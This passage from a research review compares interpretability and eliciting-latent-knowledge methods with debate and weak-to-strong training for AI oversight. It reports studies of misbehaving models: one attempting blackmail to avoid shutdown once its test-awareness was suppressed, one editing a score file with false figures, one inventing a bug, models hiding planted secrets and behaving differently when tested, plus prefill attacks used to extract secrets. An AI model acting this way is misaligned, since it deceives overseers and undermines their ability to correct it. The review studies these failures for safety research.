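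There are two reasons to doubt that the gradient methods would keep their advantage over a stronger black-box method, and the first comes from the paper's own results. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that searched for decision rules consistent with the same ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. Without access to the model's internals, the program scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. The program was given the form of the rule, but its score still shows that the ten decisions contained more information than the language model had extracted.

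The second is that the investigator received ten random cases and could not choose its own. An ordinary black-box investigator could change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changed, which is roughly what a gradient estimates. White-box access would be more useful when an overseer can't run that experiment, for example because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Most of the other tools failed because they picked up the wrong information. The logit lens mainly reflected which fact the model was reading, whether or not that fact affected the decision. Relevance patching gave much higher scores to the facts that did affect it. The investigator was also much better at naming those facts when it had the relevance patching results along with the ten decisions, even when it couldn't work out the exact rule.

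Zhong and colleagues then had an AI research agent look for something better. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, for roughly $600, and improved relevance patching by one or two points. The much larger search by Wen and colleagues had transformed the weak-to-strong results, so this small one can't show that interpretability has reached a limit. But the agent tried sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and other signals, and found no new kind of evidence.

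### How the test models were made

Training a behaviour into a model can damage the model in other ways, and the damage can change which tools work. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation. Their general chat quality was about 86% of the original model's. A language model could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's, which suggests the training changed more than the car-buying rule.

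The team retrained these models on the same rules with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, and they regained much of the ability they had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the lens's poor results in Pando, although Wang and colleagues emphasise that they found only a correlation.

They also trained medical models with planted biases about patients' race, age or gender, then had an agent audit 163 of the models. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias. On models with the age bias, steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Black-box auditing worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which fits Pando's finding that interpretability adds little when a model discloses what it is doing.

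These effects have no simple correction. A white-box tool recovered more about the racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical ability, but less about the gender bias from models that had kept more of their chat quality. A ranking of tools from one set of model organisms may not hold for another, and may hold even less well for a frontier model whose flaws arose by accident.

### Words a model doesn't write

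*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for white-box oversight. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that lists the words a model's current activations make it more likely to write later.

It works by measuring how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

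J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t in the text and t′ is the same or a later position. They average over a thousand texts to remove effects that are particular to one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score.

The researchers then tested whether the words the lens found affected the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through, although Claude never writes it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language-model interpretability, has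 independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for those words and related ones. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

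This result is valuable because steering revealed a bad tendency that the model's good behaviour under test had concealed. The tendency was limited, since the steered model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds. Developers can also reduce a model's suspicion without touching its internals, by rewriting a test to look more like ordinary use. This lowered the lens's measure of suspicion in all 11 sets of tests the team tried, but did not eliminate suspicion. Steering may be able to remove the suspicion that remains after rewriting, but the two methods would need to be compared directly on the same scenario.

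The lens also worked on two model organisms. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. The other was the model from the 2025 auditing game. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on a multiplication question, and it never showed them in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers knew the hidden objective and counted words related to it, while a real auditor would have to notice those words among dozens of others.

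Some of their examples come from real audits. In one, developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. A careful reader of the transcript would have caught the edit anyway, so the lens mainly added evidence that the model was aware of what it was doing. In another, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the lens before the model wrote any word related to deception, which suggests the lens could sometimes give an early warning. These are chosen examples, and they don't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong.

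The team also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor and scored it on 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with a natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two. But the correct answers came from earlier work with that autoencoder, and every auditor in the comparison had an interpretability tool. The experiment therefore can't show whether an auditor that only read the transcripts would have done just as well.

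A more basic limit is that much of a model's behaviour does not depend on the patterns the lens can read. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. They warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not depend on the patterns either.

### Behaviours nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test from odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected responses. An AI investigator then edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses.

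In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number program in 26 of 30 responses. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names had caused the error, and anyone could confirm that by repeating the edit.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

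None of the three tools improved predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The team had little reason to want this outcome, since all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles.

The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the true claims.

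The same tools do better on planted behaviours, possibly because narrow training leaves a concept active in the model even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word represents that word throughout a conversation. An auditor can therefore look for active concepts that are unrelated to the prompt. An ordinary mistake has its cause in the prompt, so the relevant concept is active whether or not it caused the mistake, and a list of active concepts doesn't identify the cause.

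Many researchers instead recommend using interpretability to generate hypotheses that other methods can check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it had reached its answer. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. These results don't support using interpretability this way, but four cases are too few to dismiss it.

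The test may understate what interpretability can do. It covered only tools that read activations, leaving out the J-lens, gradient methods and steering. It had to exclude steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. Every cause in the test could also be checked by editing a prompt, whereas interpretability would be most valuable where no such check exists. Anthropic already uses these tools in that situation. In the reports it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, it used them to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, usually with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

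### What interpretability has to show

Interpretability would deserve resources from debate or weak-to-strong training if it helped overseers find or explain behaviours nobody planted, and if they couldn't have done as well without access to the model's internals, given the same time and money. No published experiment has shown this. AuditBench compared interpretability tools with strong black-box methods, but its behaviours were planted. Karvonen and colleagues used natural behaviours, but their tools didn't help. The audits with the J-lens also studied natural behaviours, but nobody measured how well an auditor would have done without it.

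A fair test would give two groups of auditors the same models and the same budget. Both groups could write and edit prompts freely and have a second model generate more, since this made the black-box tools effective in AuditBench. Only one group would also have white-box tools. The test should include normal models, because a tool that finds signs of deception everywhere would take up more of overseers' time than it saved.

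Some of the cases could come from developers' past mistakes. One of the four published explanations concerned a model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data but not the replies. Developers could give auditors an old version of such a model and see which group first found the problem and its cause. They would need to choose unpublished problems so that the auditors wouldn't already know the answer.

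The test wouldn't have to be expensive. If auditors without white-box tools identified the right cause half the time, about 390 cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60% with the tools. A complete investigation in the style of Karvonen and colleagues costs $1 to $2 in model fees, so 800 would cost less than $2,000. Those cases would cover only causes that auditors can check by editing prompts. Harder cases, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test, would cost much more to establish, but an advantage for white-box tools in those cases would be the best reason to move money.

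## Can a model's hidden knowledge be drawn out directly?

Researchers can sometimes draw out a model's hidden knowledge directly, if it is knowledge that people already understand. They have recovered correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones, and secrets from models trained to keep them. They have not yet shown that their methods would work when supervisors hold a false belief, can't check it, and would accept it as the model's answer.

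Methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) often use the same tools as an audit, such as probes. But an auditor first has to find out what to look for. In ELK, the supervisor already has a question, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, and wants the model's true answer.

### Two reporters with the same training score

In the diamond-vault example, people train the reporter only on footage they can judge with confidence. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports the model's knowledge, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

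To show how the direct translator and the human simulator would work, Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor (the model that forecasts the footage) each reason with a network of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for where the diamond is. The direct translator calculates the person's variable from the predictor's by finding the diamond among those points, then reports its location. The human simulator uses only the vault's actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

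Suppose people label 1,000 clips correctly. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so nothing in the data favours the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel ten clips, the human simulator can still match all 1,000 labels because it predicts the mistakes too. The direct translator matches only 990, so the labelling errors push training towards the human simulator.

ARC tried to break this tie by improving the training data or by penalising some feature of the human simulator. For each proposal, ARC's researchers looked for a case where a bad reporter would still do at least as well in training as a good one.

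| Proposal | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who planned the tampering label the footage | That person knows what an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a very thorough observer, who still misses whatever people don't understand |
| Give the labellers AI assistants trained through debate or similar methods | People learn more of what the predictor knows | The predictor may acquire knowledge far more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
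| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating should be simpler than simulating a person | Translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, but simulating a person does not |
| Penalise slow reporters | Looking up an answer should be faster than reasoning like a person | The training questions may be easy enough for simulation to stay fast |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted footage | An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft | If a robber disables the camera first, it is clear early on that people will notice nothing |
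| Penalise inconsistent answers | Answers that only look right one at a time should conflict | The reporter learns to pass the consistency checks |

One idea in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) prize competition was to reward reporters whose answers varied more, because a person who can't see the tampering would keep answering "yes". ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to make up varied answers that all fit the footage.

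The proposal to use AI assistants matters most for choosing between debate and ELK. ARC assumed that debate and similar methods work as well as their proponents hope, and still concluded that they wouldn't solve ELK. If that is right, even complete success with debate would leave some knowledge out of reach. The argument depends on how much computation explanation requires. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the original model, and it suspects that teaching people everything the model has learned would take much more. It calls this plausible and compares a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured the difference in computation.

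The counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator, because under ARC's rules one conceivable case is enough to rule out a proposal. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the simplest approach would work in practice, and they thought a penalty on computation might still succeed with the right dataset. At the time, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

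### ARC's work since 2021

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, proposes a different plan. The first step is to find the normal reason the predicted footage shows a diamond, which is that the diamond is there. For each new case, a system would then check whether that reason still accounts for the footage, without having to translate everything the predictor knows. If the camera showed a diamond because a robber had put up a screen, the system could raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of screens.

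The plan requires explanations precise enough for a computer to apply, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on finding them. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues. In some of its newer work, ARC tries to estimate a computation's average result by analysing its structure, without running it on many samples. ARC reports fairly general methods for one class of mathematical problems, but these problems are much simpler than analysing a language model.

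Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if training can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

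That figure doesn't mean Christiano has become more pessimistic about ELK, because the goals are different and there is now a deadline. But he gave major progress a one-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2022, and ARC still has no solution it is willing to defend. He also thinks that if the current approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would be quick for such an ambitious project.

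### Searching for truth through consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that looks directly for a model's internal representation of truth without using labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so such a representation should give them opposite values, and the method searches for one that does.

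The researchers write each question in two versions, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation for each version, so that a probe can't succeed merely by detecting which word it is reading. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

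L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises indecision, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the first. Here is the loss for four possible probes on one pair of statements:

| "The Nile is in Africa" | "The Nile is not in Africa" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
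| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The probe in the last row labels every statement incorrectly, yet scores as well as the probe in the first row. Contrast-consistent search can therefore sort statements into two groups, but something else has to determine which group is true.

Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the model to give wrong answers, which is the most encouraging result for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

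*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that properties other than truth also have this structure. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent, has a loss of zero. The proof allows probes of any complexity, but a simple probe can't detect every property, so the researchers also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to film reviews, the probe tended to sort the reviews by that word rather than by whether they were positive. When the prompt gave a character's opinion of the film, the probe tended to detect that opinion.

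The second experiment is more worrying for ELK. A typical person's beliefs are also consistent, since someone who thinks the diamond is safe will deny that it is missing. A probe for human belief could therefore have as low a loss as a probe for truth, so the method does not rule out the human simulator. It may still be useful as one signal among several, as in the automated weak-to-strong method that reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.93.

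### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a better test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly in most contexts but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on contexts where the model was truthful, then tested them on prompts containing "Bob".

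This reproduces part of the problem with the two reporters. In the training contexts, a probe for the truth and a probe for what the model is about to say would give the same answers, and they differ only when Bob appears. The best method, a probe trained with labels on pairs of opposite statements, recovered 89% of the gap between the model's performance in truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

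These results are good evidence that the simplest approach, training a probe on easy questions, can find the truth when a model says something else. But the training labels were correct, and the model's errors came from an artificial rule tied to a name. The researchers did not test whether a probe would choose the truth over a false belief that many people share and that their labels partly reflect.

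Mallen and colleagues also found that anomaly detection could flag the untruthful answers, scoring 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a wider test, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) tried many kinds of detector. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but is not ready for high-stakes ones. All these detectors look for statistically unusual activations, whereas ARC's plan requires an explanation of the normal case, so their failures are only indirect evidence against it.

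### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization. It uses no human labels and does not read activations. A pretrained model gives every question in a set a provisional label, and an algorithm keeps changing the labels to make them easier to predict from one another. The main part of the score is

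Σₙ log P(label n | question n, all the other labelled questions)

The algorithm also removes contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own labels.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, the method worked about as well as training on correct labels. It also correctly identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post about 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for people. But it failed completely when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in pretraining had made that preference stand out.

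Later tests have found the same weakness in more realistic forms. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truth, one answer was much more common than the other, or some questions had no clear answer. None of the techniques they tried was reliable on any of these three challenges, and combining techniques solved only part of the problem.

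*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the log-probability that a pretrained model gives to a set of answers jointly. In its example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, while mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries has 0.175. The mayonnaise pair is more coherent even though mustard is the more popular burger sauce. The method finds answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, so any tendency towards truth has to come from pretraining.

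Their main guarantee depends on how surprising the correct answers are to that model. Let B be the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers using the model's probabilities, and N the number of questions with correct labels. If coherence is used alongside those labels, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy is about 85% if the correct answers take 50 bits to describe and 55% if they take 500. At 2,500 bits there is no guarantee. The guarantee is weakest where ELK matters most, because knowledge that contradicts what people have written is likely to take many bits to describe.

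The labels are a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that they cover a random sample of all the questions, which would include some that no person can answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that coherence alone achieves much the same thing, because the pretrained model has already learned from many correct answers. This is a conjecture that they support with a heuristic argument, and their theorem doesn't cover it. They also caution that the theorem concerns a worst-case lower bound and doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in typical use.

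Their experiments are small but interesting. A model with one billion parameters improved from 24.9% to 35.6% on school-level maths problems by repeatedly revising each answer in light of the others, and it also improved on new problems. Accuracy in individual runs peaked at an average of 45.9% about halfway through and then declined, so someone without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

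In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. The second method is a promising way for a weak judge to catch errors it doesn't understand, although Qiu and colleagues say it may not work on deception that arises naturally or through training.

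Qiu and colleagues claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. ARC's counterexample to consistency checks is a good reason to doubt this, because a reporter that simulates an intelligent person can also be consistent. A model pretrained on human writing may also find a shared human misconception easier to predict than the truth. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining rules out most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. Pretraining helps when the training text contains the correction, as it usually does for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but no such text would exist for a fact that only the model has worked out.

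### Secrets that researchers planted

A supervisor may want to know more than whether a statement is true. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

| Secret | How the model used it | What worked best when the model was asked directly |
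|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | It gave hints in a guessing game | White-box: the logit lens and sparse autoencoders |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | It followed the instruction in its answer | Black-box: prefill attacks and user persona sampling, with over 90% success |
| The user's gender | It adapted its advice | Black-box: the same two, with over 90% success |

The white-box tools also helped in the two settings where black-box techniques did best. The same tools generally did not help the auditor when applied to the original models, so the information came from the secret. But a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret. Many-shot jailbreaking and adding random noise to the activations made little difference.

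The white-box win on the secret word is weaker evidence for the white-box tools than it seems, because training had strongly suppressed that word in the model's output, which also blocked the black-box techniques. Those techniques did notably better once the researchers adapted them to the suppression. The 90% figures also need context, because an auditor guessing the user's gender at random would be right half the time, and for the encoded instruction the auditor had five guesses, of which only the best counted.

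A planted word is much easier to find than knowledge no supervisor can check. The auditor knew that the model had a secret and what kind it was. In one example, the logit lens listed "gold" among words such as "sorry", and an auditor looking for a secret word could easily pick the right one. In the vault, a list containing "diamond" and "camera" would not show whether the diamond was gone. The researchers could also tune their techniques on models whose secrets they knew.

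The larger difference is that "gold" is already a human concept, whereas a model that has discovered a new way to corrupt a camera's memory may represent it in terms no person would recognise. The model also might not be deliberately hiding anything. A human simulator gives a false answer because training rewarded it for saying what people believe, so a technique that defeats deliberate secrecy might only produce the same false answer.

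### What would count as progress or failure?

A method would make clear progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) if it produced truthful reports on questions that people are known to get wrong, without using labels from those questions. The experimenters would need to know the truth from evidence that the supervisors never see. They would also need to show that the model knows the truth, since ELK can't be tested on knowledge the model doesn't have. They could do this, for example, by showing that the model's predictions get worse when they remove that information.

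Such questions separate the two reporters well. With two possible answers, a perfect direct translator would score 100%, a guesser would average 50% and a perfect human simulator would score 0%. A score far below 50% would be informative, because the model would need information about what people believe to be wrong so often. With 400 questions, a guesser would score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of tests.

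The thresholds here are this reference's own. Progress would mean scoring at least 80% on these questions in three unrelated subjects, including one where the right answers appear nowhere in the training text. Failure would mean scoring below 50% in three model families while the same reporters scored above 90% on questions people can check. The low scores would also have to stay below 50% after an automated search for better methods that had no access to the final questions. Meeting the standard for progress would not give ARC the worst-case guarantee it wants.

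Current results meet neither standard. The probes for quirky models came closest in design, but the false answers came from an artificial rule, not from the people supplying the labels. Internal coherence maximization overcame real misconceptions without labels, but people had already written the corrections. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original vault problem. The task in its datasets is to determine whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or interference with the measurements. Several techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets, but none reached the best possible performance.

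A stronger test would use supervisors whose mistakes are systematic and easy to predict. Researchers could train a predictor on a simulated laboratory with physical laws that no text describes, then teach a weaker model a plausible but false account of those laws. The weaker model would label only the cases where its account gives the right answer. The predictor would also read enough of the weaker model's judgments to predict its answers, so that training could produce either an honest reporter or one that repeats what the weaker model would say. The researchers could then ask about cases where the false account fails to see which reporter they had trained. They could repeat this with larger predictors to see whether honest reporting becomes more or less common as the gap between predictor and supervisor grows.

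## Which oversight failures would the alternatives share?

Interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would share several of the failures that could undermine debate and weak-to-strong training. These alternatives help most when a model has the right answer but its output doesn't convey it. If the model lacks the answer, no tool can extract it. If judges rely on how convincing something sounds, evidence from inside a model can mislead them just as a debater can.

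A bad result is therefore a poor guide to where resources should go until someone has found its cause.

| Cause of failure | Test that identifies it | Case for interpretability | Case for ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student copies its supervisor's errors | A probe trained on correct labels does much better than the student's own answers | Stronger for tools that don't learn from the supervisor's labels | Stronger for methods that don't learn from the supervisor's labels |
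| The model has no usable representation of the target | That probe does badly at every layer, and a few correct examples don't help | No stronger | No stronger |
| Style sways the judge | Verdicts change when researchers rewrite an argument without changing its claims | Stronger if an experiment can check the evidence | Stronger if the judge relies on a reporter's tested accuracy |
| Nobody can find the argument's flaw | The judge gets it right once the honest debater learns where the flaw is | Stronger if a debater knows the conclusion is false | Stronger if a debater knows the conclusion is false |
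| The critic is no better than the judge | Critic and judge score about the same when they assess solutions separately | Slightly stronger, if the solver can recognise its own errors | Slightly stronger, if the solver can recognise its own errors |

### Copied errors

A student that repeats its teacher's mistakes may or may not know the right answers, but the first step is to confirm that it is copying. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have repeated at least 10 of the teacher's 30 mistakes. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) also found that copying limited how accurate a strong model could become.

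Researchers can train a probe on correct labels to test whether a student model contains right answers that it doesn't give. Burns and colleagues did this with the final layer of strong models on some of their language tasks. Probes on the pretrained models averaged 72% accuracy. Probes on the same models after fine-tuning on weak labels averaged 78%, noticeably better than the fine-tuned models' own answers. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the students, even though the students still repeated some of their teachers' errors.

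The probe might have learned the task from the correct labels, in which case the student didn't know the answers. But the researchers also found that the largest models, given five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, did about as well on many tasks as models fine-tuned on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or science, so these models must already have known most of what they needed, which makes it less likely that the labels taught the probe the task.

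A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds in it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as a well-established limit of probing. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would need to remove it and see whether the model performs worse.

If the student does know better, the knowledge may be fairly easy to recover. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) studied networks that had memorised their training data and found, using simple probes, that the networks' internal layers generalised better than their outputs. Using a linear probe to edit the networks' weights immediately improved the outputs in many cases.

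None of this helps a method that learns from the same faulty labels. For the same reason that a student copies its teacher, a reporter trained on human labels can become a human simulator, which gives the answer a human would give rather than the true one. EleutherAI's probes learned from the weak teacher's labels, and on some datasets they did far worse than an ordinary student. EleutherAI attributes this to the labels fitting the teacher's rules of thumb better than the truth. The student can learn the truth only if pretraining has given it a strong bias toward it.

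If copying is the cause, the extra money should go to methods that use evidence other than the supervisor's labels. Contrast-consistent search uses logical consistency, and the probes for quirky models used correct labels. Searching for consistency can still turn up a widely shared false belief, so avoiding the supervisor's labels does not guarantee success.

### Missing knowledge

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows how much weak-to-strong training can depend on what a model learned earlier. In its mathematical model, the correct reward for a task depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to an s-dimensional subspace containing this direction, and the weak teacher's labels help the student find it there.

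The number of examples the student needs grows with s^(3/2), however large d is. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Standard training without the head start needs about d^(p−1) examples, where p is higher when the signal is fainter. For p = 4, that is a trillion. Part of the reduction comes from a more efficient training rule, but the student can ignore the other dimensions only because pretraining has ruled them out.

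The theorem covers only cases where the subspace contains the right direction. If that direction is missing, neither training on weak labels nor using a probe can recover it. The theorem also requires a teacher that is nearly right, so it doesn't explain how a student could overcome large, systematic errors.

It is hard to show that a model lacks the knowledge. The linear probes on pretrained models scored ten points below fine-tuning, possibly because the models represented some answers in a form that a linear probe on the last layer can't read. Researchers should also try more flexible probes, earlier layers and prompts with a few correct examples. If all of these fail but training on thousands of correct labels works, the labels probably taught the model the task. Neither interpretability nor ELK would then be a better use of the money, because overseers would need a new source of correct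 answers.

### Judges who respond to style

Liu and colleagues showed how to test for this cause by rewriting one side's arguments, which moved verdicts towards that side. Internal evidence could help, because a model's activations may be more accurate than its writing. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered accurate information about the situation from a model whose final output was biased.

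In both debate and interpretability, whoever presents the evidence can steer how the judge interprets it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that this can happen in a debate even when the statements are accurate and the verdict is correct. Similarly, if an interpretability tool lists fifty active features, whoever chooses five to show the judge can choose the ones that support a particular explanation.

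Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which language models' explanations saved people time but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

A judge may need something other than a correct account of what influenced a decision. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) tested SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a decision. The judge's accuracy rose to about 70% when it saw the six most important features, but it rose higher when it saw evidence chosen by agents designed to argue for the decision. SHAP usually treats a model as a black box, so this result is only indirect evidence about tools that read activations.

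The judge has more reason to trust evidence when an experiment can check a prediction based on it. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a suitable standard: if researchers change a network's parameters in line with an interpretation, its behaviour should change as expected. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude meets a similar standard. A judge can confirm that result without trusting anyone's description of the activations.

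Researchers could also run a placebo test, giving judges the real description of a model's activations in some cases and an equally fluent description from an unrelated case in others. If the unrelated descriptions changed verdicts just as often, judges would be responding to the writing, and the money spent on the tool would have achieved little.

### Flaws that nobody can find

If a false argument wins a debate, researchers can rerun the debate after telling the honest debater where the flaw is. A correct verdict the second time would show that the difficulty was finding the flaw. If the judge is still wrong, the more likely cause is a weak judge or the opponent's rhetoric. Researchers could run this test on proofs or programs after planting a single error in each.

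Internal evidence could settle some of these debates without anyone finding the flaw. In the example of the 600-digit number, both debaters know it isn't prime, although neither can find a factor. A judge who could reliably read that belief wouldn't need the factor. Barnes and Christiano suggest that models know some things through step-by-step reasoning and others by generalising from data, and that debate is suited to checking the first kind. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that debate can verify. They say that to supervise those decisions, people must either find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws or be able to trust what models have learned from data.

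Their recipe for a misleading argument also shows when internal evidence would be useless. The dishonest debater starts with an answer that may or may not be true, then keeps adding plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and there are ten independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. A debater that knows the answer is wrong can therefore be almost certain that the argument contains an error without knowing where. But if the debater doesn't know whether the answer is right, its activations contain no judgment about the answer for a tool to detect. To tell these cases apart, researchers could test what the debaters believe before assigning them sides.

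Researchers should also try a possible repair to debate before moving resources in response to this failure. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover's average payoff can indicate whether training has worked. The payoff falls below a known threshold if the debaters can't break claims into well-supported parts they can answer. In the paper's example, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer may be unable to find a bug, but it can estimate where bugs are likely and give the code low marks until the first AI supplies enough tests.

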